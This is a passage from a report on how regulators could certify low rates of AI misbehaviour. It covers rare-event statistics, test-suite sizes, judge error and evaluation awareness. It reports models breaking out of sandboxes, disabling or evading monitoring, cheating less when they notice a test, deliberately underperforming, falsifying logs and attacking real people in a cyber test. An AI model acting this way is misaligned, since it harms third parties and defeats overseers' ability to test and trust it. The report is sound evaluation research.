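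They varied 12 features independently of each other. Six were "strategic", meaning that they would matter to a system pursuing a goal:

- whether the model had a stated goal
- whether its goal conflicted with people's goals
- whether it faced a threat such as replacement
- whether people would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its written reasoning was supposedly private

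The other six were instructions to avoid misbehaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the labels around the model's reasoning. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted this equation to the results:

> odds of unsanctioned behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting level for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. The effects add in the exponent, so each feature multiplies the odds. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, the odds are 1 to 99. Two features that each double the odds would raise them to 4 to 99, or about 3.9 per cent of runs.

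Strategic features accounted for about half of the explained differences in behaviour overall, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most models. Giving the model a goal changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did introducing a conflict with people's goals. The team found no overall sign that strategic features mattered more or less in more capable models, but found some evidence that these models were more sensitive to goal conflicts.

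Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences, although the team thought its clues about success may have been too subtle. Explicit instructions to avoid misbehaviour or to consult people had some of the largest effects. A customer could therefore change a model's propensity considerably by editing a paragraph of its instructions.

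In one of the environments, a correct count can make possibly harmless behavior look like sabotage. The user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the testers count a failure to send it as unsanctioned. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email unless their goals conflicted with the user's. In the transcripts of the failures, the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which the team thought might be a harmless response to a tense situation.

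The study reports how features change the rate of misbehaviour and puts much less weight on the rate itself. In the first versions of most tests, the models never misbehaved, so the researchers reworked the environments until some models did. A rate measured in a scenario adjusted to produce misbehaviour is a poor guide to how often it happens elsewhere.

The adjustments can also distort comparisons. Suppose researchers write a scenario with a threat to the model and keep changing the details until it misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they picked details that happened to work with the threat present. The AISI team reduced this problem by trying its changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The team still doubted how well its findings would carry over to ordinary use, partly because some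 models visibly recognised they were being tested.

Someone drafting a certificate can best use the study to decide what the description of the situations must include. For example, the description would have to specify the system prompt in detail but could probably leave out the labels around the model's reasoning.

The method of counting violations also limits how low a rate anyone can certify. The team used AI models as judges and refined their instructions until the judges rarely made mistakes. Rare mistakes do little harm to a comparison, but they matter much more near a low threshold. If a judge wrongly flagged one clean run in 1,000, a model that never misbehaved would appear to have ten times the violations allowed by a limit of one in 10,000. People could recheck the flagged runs, but finding violations that the judge missed would be much harder because they could be in any of the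 unflagged runs.

### Placing models and tasks on one scale

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that an ordinary propensity score depends on the test's mix of situations and often confuses propensity with capability. They instead adapt a method from the statistics of exams, which places a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. For capability, the standard formula is:

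> P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases. The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve and is one half when ability equals difficulty.

More capability never hurts in this formula, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Take a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, and both would miss the best option. The authors therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

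> P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

The factor *A* makes the highest probability equal to 1. The authors set this question's limits at −3 and 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. If *a* starts at 1 and rises slightly, as their method requires for a band of this width, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 does so 54 per cent of the time, and a model at 2 does so 17 per cent of the time.

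A regulator would rarely need the lower limit, because the rate at which a model disables its monitoring can hardly be too low. Without that limit, the formula becomes a single S-shaped curve again. The common scale could still be very useful, because a regulator might be able to use it to predict a model's behaviour in an untested situation.

To test the method, the team wrote around 250 questions for each of four propensities, such as risk aversion. The questions were easy, so that the answers would depend on propensity more than ability. Twelve models answered them under system prompts of seven strengths, from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other. The measured propensity usually followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, though GPT-4o's correlation for introversion was only 0.60. The models also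 differed without a push in either direction. One Llama 3.2 model scored −2.79 for caution, which is close to the reckless end of the scale.

The team then used the results to predict which questions a model would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including law school and civil service exams. They compared predictions based on capabilities alone with predictions that also used propensities. They scored each set of predictions by the probability of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding propensities raised this score by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the predictor's training, and predictions improved for ten of the 12 models. On benchmarks the predictor had trained on, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance.

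This is a small improvement, but certification most needs improvement on unfamiliar tasks. According to the paper, propensities will probably matter more when models carry out long tasks on their own. The method would have to do much better there before a regulator could rely on it.

Predictions of very rare behaviour also depend on the exact shape of the curve. Statisticians sometimes use another S-shaped curve, based on the bell curve, which can be scaled to stay within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere. The two are therefore hard to distinguish by testing at moderate rates. But where the logistic curve gives a probability of one in 10,000, the other gives about one in 30 million. A tester who measured a model's behaviour only at rates between 5 and 95 per cent could not safely extend the curve to a threshold of one in 10,000.

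### Adding pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous capabilities. It gave models simulated tools for work in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, a safe tool and a harmful tool could do the same job. The instructions stated that either tool would work, prohibited the harmful one and described the damage it would cause.

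The safe tool then failed every time. Error messages indicated a fault in the underlying system, so that the model would not spend time trying to fix it. Meanwhile, the model received up to twelve messages for each kind of pressure, which were increasingly urgent and came from increasingly senior people. The pressures included deadlines, shortages of resources and the prospect of more autonomy. A scenario ended when the model used the harmful tool or the messages ran out. With 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, there were 5,874 tasks.

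Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a score of 79.0 per cent under pressure. OpenAI's o3 did best of the four models highlighted, but its score also rose under pressure. Giving the harmful tools innocent-sounding names raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. One tool was renamed from "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode", but kept the same function and warnings. A test with only alarming names would therefore have greatly underestimated this model's propensity.

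The paper also found a wide gap between what models said they knew about the safety rules and what they did. Asking a model how it would behave is a bit like accepting a state's declaration without an inspection.

A score of 79 per cent does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro would choose a harmful tool in 79 per cent of real tasks. The safe tool never worked, so the model could finish the job only by breaking the rules. The length of the test matters as well. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of using the harmful tool after each of twelve messages, it would have used it by the end in 46 per cent of scenarios:

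> 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The figure would be 14 per cent after only three messages. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models under the same pressure and to finding kinds of pressure that a certificate should cover. A regulator would have to find out separately how often customers' tasks involve both a broken tool and an angry manager.

### How capability affects the score

A count of behaviour can change because the model's abilities changed, even if its propensity did not. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* illustrates this with honesty and truthfulness. An honest model gives the answer it believes, while a truthful one gives the correct answer, which also requires knowledge. Suppose a model gives the answer it believes 95 per cent of the time, and its beliefs are correct on 60 per cent of questions. If its other answers are all wrong, it will answer 57 per cent of questions truthfully.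 If a later version is equally honest but has correct beliefs on 90 per cent of questions, the figure rises to about 86 per cent. A company could wrongly present this rise as a great improvement in honesty.

The error can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in 10 per cent of tasks and succeeds in 1 per cent of those attempts, so that it disables its monitoring in 0.1 per cent of tasks. If its successor tries in 2 per cent of tasks and succeeds half the time, the rate is 1 per cent. The measured rate has risen tenfold even though the propensity has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level.

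Counting attempts instead of successes helps separate a model's propensity from its capability, which is why the invented certificate earlier in this report covers a model that "tries to" disable its monitoring. But testers have to recognise failed attempts, and a more capable model may be better at hiding them. Greater capability could therefore raise or lower the measured rate of harmful behaviour.

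Sehwag and colleagues designed their paired tools to give every model the means to act, which removes some of this confusion. The tools don't fully separate propensity from capability, because the safe tool needs information that the model has to collect first, while the harmful one needs no inputs. A weak model might choose the harmful tool because it is easier to use. This may not have mattered much, since Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability was largely unrelated to the propensity they measured.

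### Anthropic's sandbox figures

AI companies now publish propensity results for new models. One set, from November 2026, covers Anthropic's tests of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment meant to contain what a model does) that the company had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

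If all the models faced the same scenarios, these results are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 has a much lower propensity than Mythos 5 to break out in situations like these. Its breakout rate was about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's, and its odds of breaking out were about a twentieth. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the drop, because Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to be meaningful unless the number of scenarios was very large.

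The 3.1 per cent is a rate for one type of situation, so it supplies only one p in the formula. Calculating a propensity across customers' tasks also requires the share of tasks that offer a similar opportunity. Suppose the model behaves in those tasks as it did in the test. If one task in 1,000 offers the opportunity, such tasks would account for about 0.3 breakouts per 10,000 tasks overall. If one in 50 does, they would account for 6.2. The same test result is therefore consistent with either a pass or a fail under a limit of one breakout in 10,000 tasks.

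Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a different rate for Mythos 5 in another test. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off. In nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Neither 21 nor 39 per cent is the model's overall propensity, because the two tests counted different actions in different situations.

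Rates from real use can be far lower than those from sandbox tests. Anthropic reported that a group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored. This figure covers a different model and a different list of actions, so it can't show how much the sandbox tests exaggerate. It also depends on the monitoring detecting the actions. But it comes from work that people actually gave the model, which a certificate for ordinary use would have to describe.

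The sandbox rate also does not show why a model broke out. Anthropic judged that when Mythos 5.1 took unwanted actions, it was trying to complete the user's task rather than "pursuing any independent goal". If the same is true of Mythos 5.2, clearer instructions might reduce the rate further. Training a model on similar scenarios could also reduce it, but the model might still get around restrictions in other ways. Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company has barely estimated this effect.

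Finally, the result might not apply to every product built on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's safeguards block a request in one of these areas, an older Claude model answers it instead. A Fable customer may therefore get answers from two models in one conversation, and a certificate for the product would have to cover both.

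## How many clean tests a threshold requires

A tester can copy an AI model and run it millions of times, but arms inspectors could not replay Iraq's history to see how often its government would have built a weapon. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a rate measured on one copy holds for all of them in the same conditions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. But if it behaves the same way in both, repeated testing can put an upper limit on its propensity over a stated mix of situations. Setting that limit lower takes more tests.

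### The rule of three

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each test, it gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, and it gets through n tests cleanly with probability:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

At 95 per cent confidence, a model exactly at the limit should get through all the tests no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

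> n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If n tests are all clean, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate p of the behaviour being tested for is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of one attempt to disable monitoring in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 clean tests.

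Arms inspectors work with far smaller numbers. Even if the OPCW had chosen the sites for its 200 industry inspections in 2025 at random, found nothing wrong and never missed a violation, that record would still be consistent with violations at 1.5 per cent of sites.

Requiring a perfect record often rejects good models. A model that misbehaves once in 20,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures leads to fewer false accusations without adding false certifications. With 170,000 tests and up to 10 failures allowed, a model at the limit still passes just under 5 per cent of the time, while the model with half the permitted rate passes 76 per cent of the time.

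### What existing test suites can show

Published test suites are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analysed eight of them. One is StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were one in 1,000, it would get through the whole set without a failure 73.1 per cent of the time:

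> 0.999³¹³ ≈ 0.731

If a model's true failure rate is one in 1,000, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5 per cent, and the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. If the true rate is one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Kaur assumed these failure rates, so the analysis is about the size of the suites and not the safety of any particular model.

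A clean result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 200. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another of the suites, lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same clean run lowers it only to 44 per cent.

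Kaur recommends that companies publish the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers that a clean run supports. For 520 prompts, that bound is about one in 174, which sounds much less reassuring than "no harmful answers observed" but describes the same result.

### One in a million

The same formula extends to much rarer failures:

| True failure rate | Chance that 313 prompts show no failure | Clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence | Average failures in a billion uses |
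|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | about 3 million | 1,000 |

A billion uses is not many for a popular product. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

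For the worst harms, a regulator might want to know that a model would misbehave less than once in a billion uses on average. By the rule of three, this would take about three billion clean tests, so the developer would have to run the model three times as much in testing as in service.

Three million tests are more realistic, at least for a large company. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that it processes around 10¹⁵ tokens (word fragments) a month for Gemini, or nearly 400 million a second. At that rate, three million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about eight seconds. Three million long tasks of a million tokens each would take more than two hours of Google's entire capacity for Gemini, and an outside tester has far less capacity. People or software would also have to judge all the results.

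### Steering a model towards failure

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. One way is to alter the model so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as a fraction of a failure:

> weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ its probability from the altered model

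Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each appearance then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, it would probably not appear.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used steering to estimate how often five fairly small models answer the StrongREJECT requests harmfully. They compared a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and added a multiple of the difference to its activity while it wrote. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word. When the team drew 10,000 answers to each request,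 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Estimates made with steering generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

Dorman and colleagues biased sampling in a different way to estimate how often a tiny story-writing model wrote text that was very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at some point and had the model rewrite the ending, favouring the less readable versions, then corrected for this preference. With about as many tokens as direct sampling, they could study stories orders of magnitude rarer.

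Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by changing the model's weights. They estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used to change the weights. But these were simple events, such as a particular token appearing in the output, chosen because the team could calculate their true probabilities by other means and check the estimates. The larger of the two models also had only about 2.6 billion weights. With 128 samples per estimate, one in 20 estimates for the rarest events was typically off by a factor of 16 or more.

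These methods usually require access to the model's weights, which companies may refuse to give outsiders. They also assume that the altered model fails in all the important ways that the original does. Suppose the original can fail in two ways, one with a probability of one in a million and the other with a probability of nine in a million. If the alteration makes the first common but leaves the second as rare as before, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that 1,000 samples from the altered model will contain no example of the second. The estimate will then be about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate.

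The formula is still right on average, because the second kind of failure will very occasionally appear and produce a huge overestimate. But a regulator with only one estimate will almost certainly have one that is too low, and nothing in the samples will show this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". A high estimate comes with examples of failure that people can read, but a low one may mean only that the alteration missed the main way of failing, so relying on it risks a false certification.

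### Splitting a failure into stages

Another approach divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each of six stages, given that it reached the one before, it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the last. Estimating six one-in-ten probabilities takes thousands of samples instead of millions.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to estimate how often a model writes an enormously long answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes that left the answer above 878 tokens, and again took the longest tenth. The cut-off rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the final group, about a third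 of answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens:

> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003

The whole estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling would have found about one such answer in that many. The method needed no access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could use it. The team compared it with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed. The team does not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

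This works because length comes in degrees. An answer of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but it is less clear what counts as partway to disabling a monitor. A tester could score preparatory steps, such as looking for the monitor's settings, but might then miss a model that disabled the monitor without preparation.

Liu and colleagues divide the writing of a single answer into stages. Their program starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies partial answers from groups that seem likely to turn harmful and drops some from the more ordinary groups. The copies split the original's probability. If ten copies replace a partial answer that represented one in 1,000 answers, each copy represents one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to patterns of activity inside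 the model.

Liu and colleagues' method gives estimates that are right on average however the program forms its groups, but the estimates vary widely when the groups are poor. In a test on a small story-writing model that produced about 1.2 toxic stories per 100,000, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91 per cent of runs. The best grouping was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

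The method may still suit regulators, because they can reuse the samples if they redefine the behaviour. When the team broadened its definition of a toxic story, its old samples gave estimates within about 14 per cent of those from direct sampling. Reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58 per cent too low under the broadest definition.

### Proving a bound

An estimate can be wrong by chance, so some researchers have tried to prove limits instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the exact probability of any complete answer. If a search finds several different harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a proven minimum for the model's rate of harmful answers. The search may have missed other harmful answers, but these can only raise the rate.

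Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) built such a search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. The search explores the possible answers to one prompt as a branching tree, starting with branches that are fairly probable and whose internal activity resembles that of harmful answers. In one experiment, they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. The search proved that the model's rate of harmful answers was at least four in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same small budget found no harmful answers, so it showed only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was below 5.2 per cent.

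The harmful answers the team found show that the model's rate of harmful answers is at least four in 10 million. The team concludes that the model therefore cannot be certified as safe, which would be true if the permitted rate were zero. But this minimum does not breach a limit of one in 10,000. Certification requires a maximum rate, which the search does not provide. Proving a maximum of one in 10,000 by listing answers would mean finding harmless ones that together make up 99.99 per cent of the probability. Unless the answers are very short, there are far too many to list.

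The proof also depends on the definition of harm. The experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, one of which was acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The bound is mathematically certain, but it applies only to the appearance of those names in answers to one prompt.

### Whether the tests are independent

The rule of three assumes that each test is a fresh trial, but test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur gives a standard correction for this:

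> effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 tests provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. A clean run then supports a limit of about 3.4 in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000. Kaur warns that this is a rough approximation, but ignoring the correlation clearly makes the limit too low.

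Because a model can be copied, testers can easily run one prompt a million times and mistake its failure rate for the rate on similar prompts. The runs measure the rate on that prompt very precisely, but the rate on a slightly altered prompt may be very different. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording one request raised the estimated rate of harmful answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

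Tests are also harder to count when a person attacks the model. Kaur points out that an expert who tries 100 prompts, each chosen after seeing the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. But suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign would then be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts used to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. To learn the campaign's success rates, testers would have to try it on models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

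Failures in use may not be independent either. Every customer's copy has the same weaknesses, so if a prompt that triggers a failure spreads online, 1,000 failures that would otherwise be spread over a billion uses could occur in an afternoon.

### Whether the judge is right

The AI models that judge the answers also make mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for these mistakes with a formula that amounts to:

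> rate of flags = false-flag rate + (detection rate − false-flag rate) × true failure rate

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000. A model that never fails will get 10 flags per 10,000 runs, and a model at a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs will get 10.9. Telling these two models apart, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, would take about 1.4 million tests instead of 30,000. The tester would also need to know the false-flag rate precisely. If that rate were really 1.1 in 1,000, even the model that never fails would appear over the limit.

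Testers could remove the false flags by rechecking flagged runs by hand, since 30,000 clean runs would produce only about 30 of them. Missed failures would still raise the number of tests required, though only to about 33,000 if the judge catches 90 per cent of failures. If it catches 10 per cent, the number rises to about 300,000.

The detection rate is therefore the main concern. Testers could measure it by planting known failures among the runs, but a model's own failures might be harder to spot. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. Running more tests will not reveal a kind of failure that the judge never catches.

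### Whether the tests match real use

A clean run puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mix of situations tested. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another test suite to 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the suites may be closer to what real attackers write, as their designers intended.

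If 1 per cent of real tasks are unlike anything in the test, and the model might fail in all of them, 30,000 clean results show only that the overall failure rate is below about 1.01 per cent, which is about 100 times the limit in the example. Lowering that bound requires either better tests or an argument that the model will behave similarly on the untested tasks.

Drawing the tests at random from real use avoids having to list the situations, because each type of task appears in proportion to its share of use. The rule of three then applies to the whole mix, including situations nobody thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes close to random sampling by giving a new model the openings of past conversations. But those conversations come from past customers using an older model, and people may ask a more capable model to do different things.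 Attackers will also look for whatever the sample missed. A certificate based on such a sample would therefore need fresh samples from time to time.

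## What follows when a model recognises a test

Test results will mislead a regulator if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if drawing the tests from real use has got the mix of situations right. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras will never be caught by one, however many the police install. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is or may be being tested, can make a certificate misleading in the same way.

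Arms inspectors have long dealt with sites that were prepared for their visits. Soviet officials, for example, cleaned up their institutes before the visits of January 1991. People needed time to hide the evidence, which is one reason inspectors want short notice. Unlike a fermenter, an AI model may itself be able to detect an inspection from the wording of its task, and its behaviour can change at once, without help from its developer. Even an honest developer who wants an accurate result may therefore get a misleading one.

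### Noticing a test, saying so and acting differently

A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it would have otherwise. The result is misleading only if recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, but most published figures cover whether models notice or mention tests, which is easier to measure.

OpenAI researchers measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by showing it records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the model correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the records in each group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.38 per cent of the records from real use for tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

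A model that can identify tests when asked may not mention them unprompted. In a group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 identified 99.99 per cent of the records as tests when asked. While it was working on those tests, its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8 per cent of cases. Counting mentions can therefore greatly understate how often a model can recognise a test.

Newer models also often raise the possibility that they are being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning such a test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The AISI and Apollo figures come from different tests,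 so they can't show which company's models notice tests more often. The fall in Apollo's figure could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol notices tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

Some of this awareness seems to develop in ordinary training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of the o3 model's training that aimed only to make it more capable. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call any reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised "metagaming", and suspect that it generally helps models score well. If so, companies may keep strengthening it unintentionally.

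The later safety training had mixed effects. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent late in the capability training to 0.7 per cent in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The authors could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent, so more reasoning about oversight does not always go with better behaviour.

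### Which way the behaviour changes

A tester can measure the effect of awareness by changing what the model believes about its situation and keeping everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line at the start of a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a regulator whose tests were that easy to recognise would see only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating on such a task.

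Apollo Research had already found an effect in the same direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite in long tasks where a model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The correct purpose and a wrong purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real work were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistook a safety test for a test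 of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

Believing that a situation is a simulation can also remove a reason for restraint. In an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. That belief does not fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

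Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement from training could well carry over to real use, but one that depends on recognising the test might not.

A model that recognises a test may therefore be wrongly certified if it behaves better than usual, or wrongly accused if it behaves worse. A regulator needs what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model that recognised every test could still be certified if this never changed its behaviour. It makes sense to study a model's behaviour separately from its ability to recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly,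 Kirk and colleagues, 2026) does this for four models, examining both how readily each sabotages safety research and how well it can distinguish tests from deployment.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly inclined, meaning that it would exceed the threshold in real use. A well-inclined model always passes the test. If a badly inclined one would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if it recognises the test well enough to pass 95 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

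> (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.095

The probability falls only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, so the regulator has learned almost nothing.

More tests would help if the model's mistakes in recognising them were independent. Suppose a model with bad propensities fails to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehaves whenever that happens. It would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests. But if all the tests share a clue, such as the same unusual formatting, the model may recognise every one, and the extra tests would add nothing. A model might also behave well whenever it was in doubt. It would then pass more tests, but it would also behave better in real work that looked like a test.

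Recognition also weakens the limits that testers can calculate from clean runs. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model considers that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of tests but never in real use, and that it always behaves well when it considers this. Only the other 4 per cent of tests would be informative, so 30,000 clean tests would count as about 1,200 and support a limit of one in 400 instead of one in 10,000. AISI's 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

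### The non-identifiability theorem

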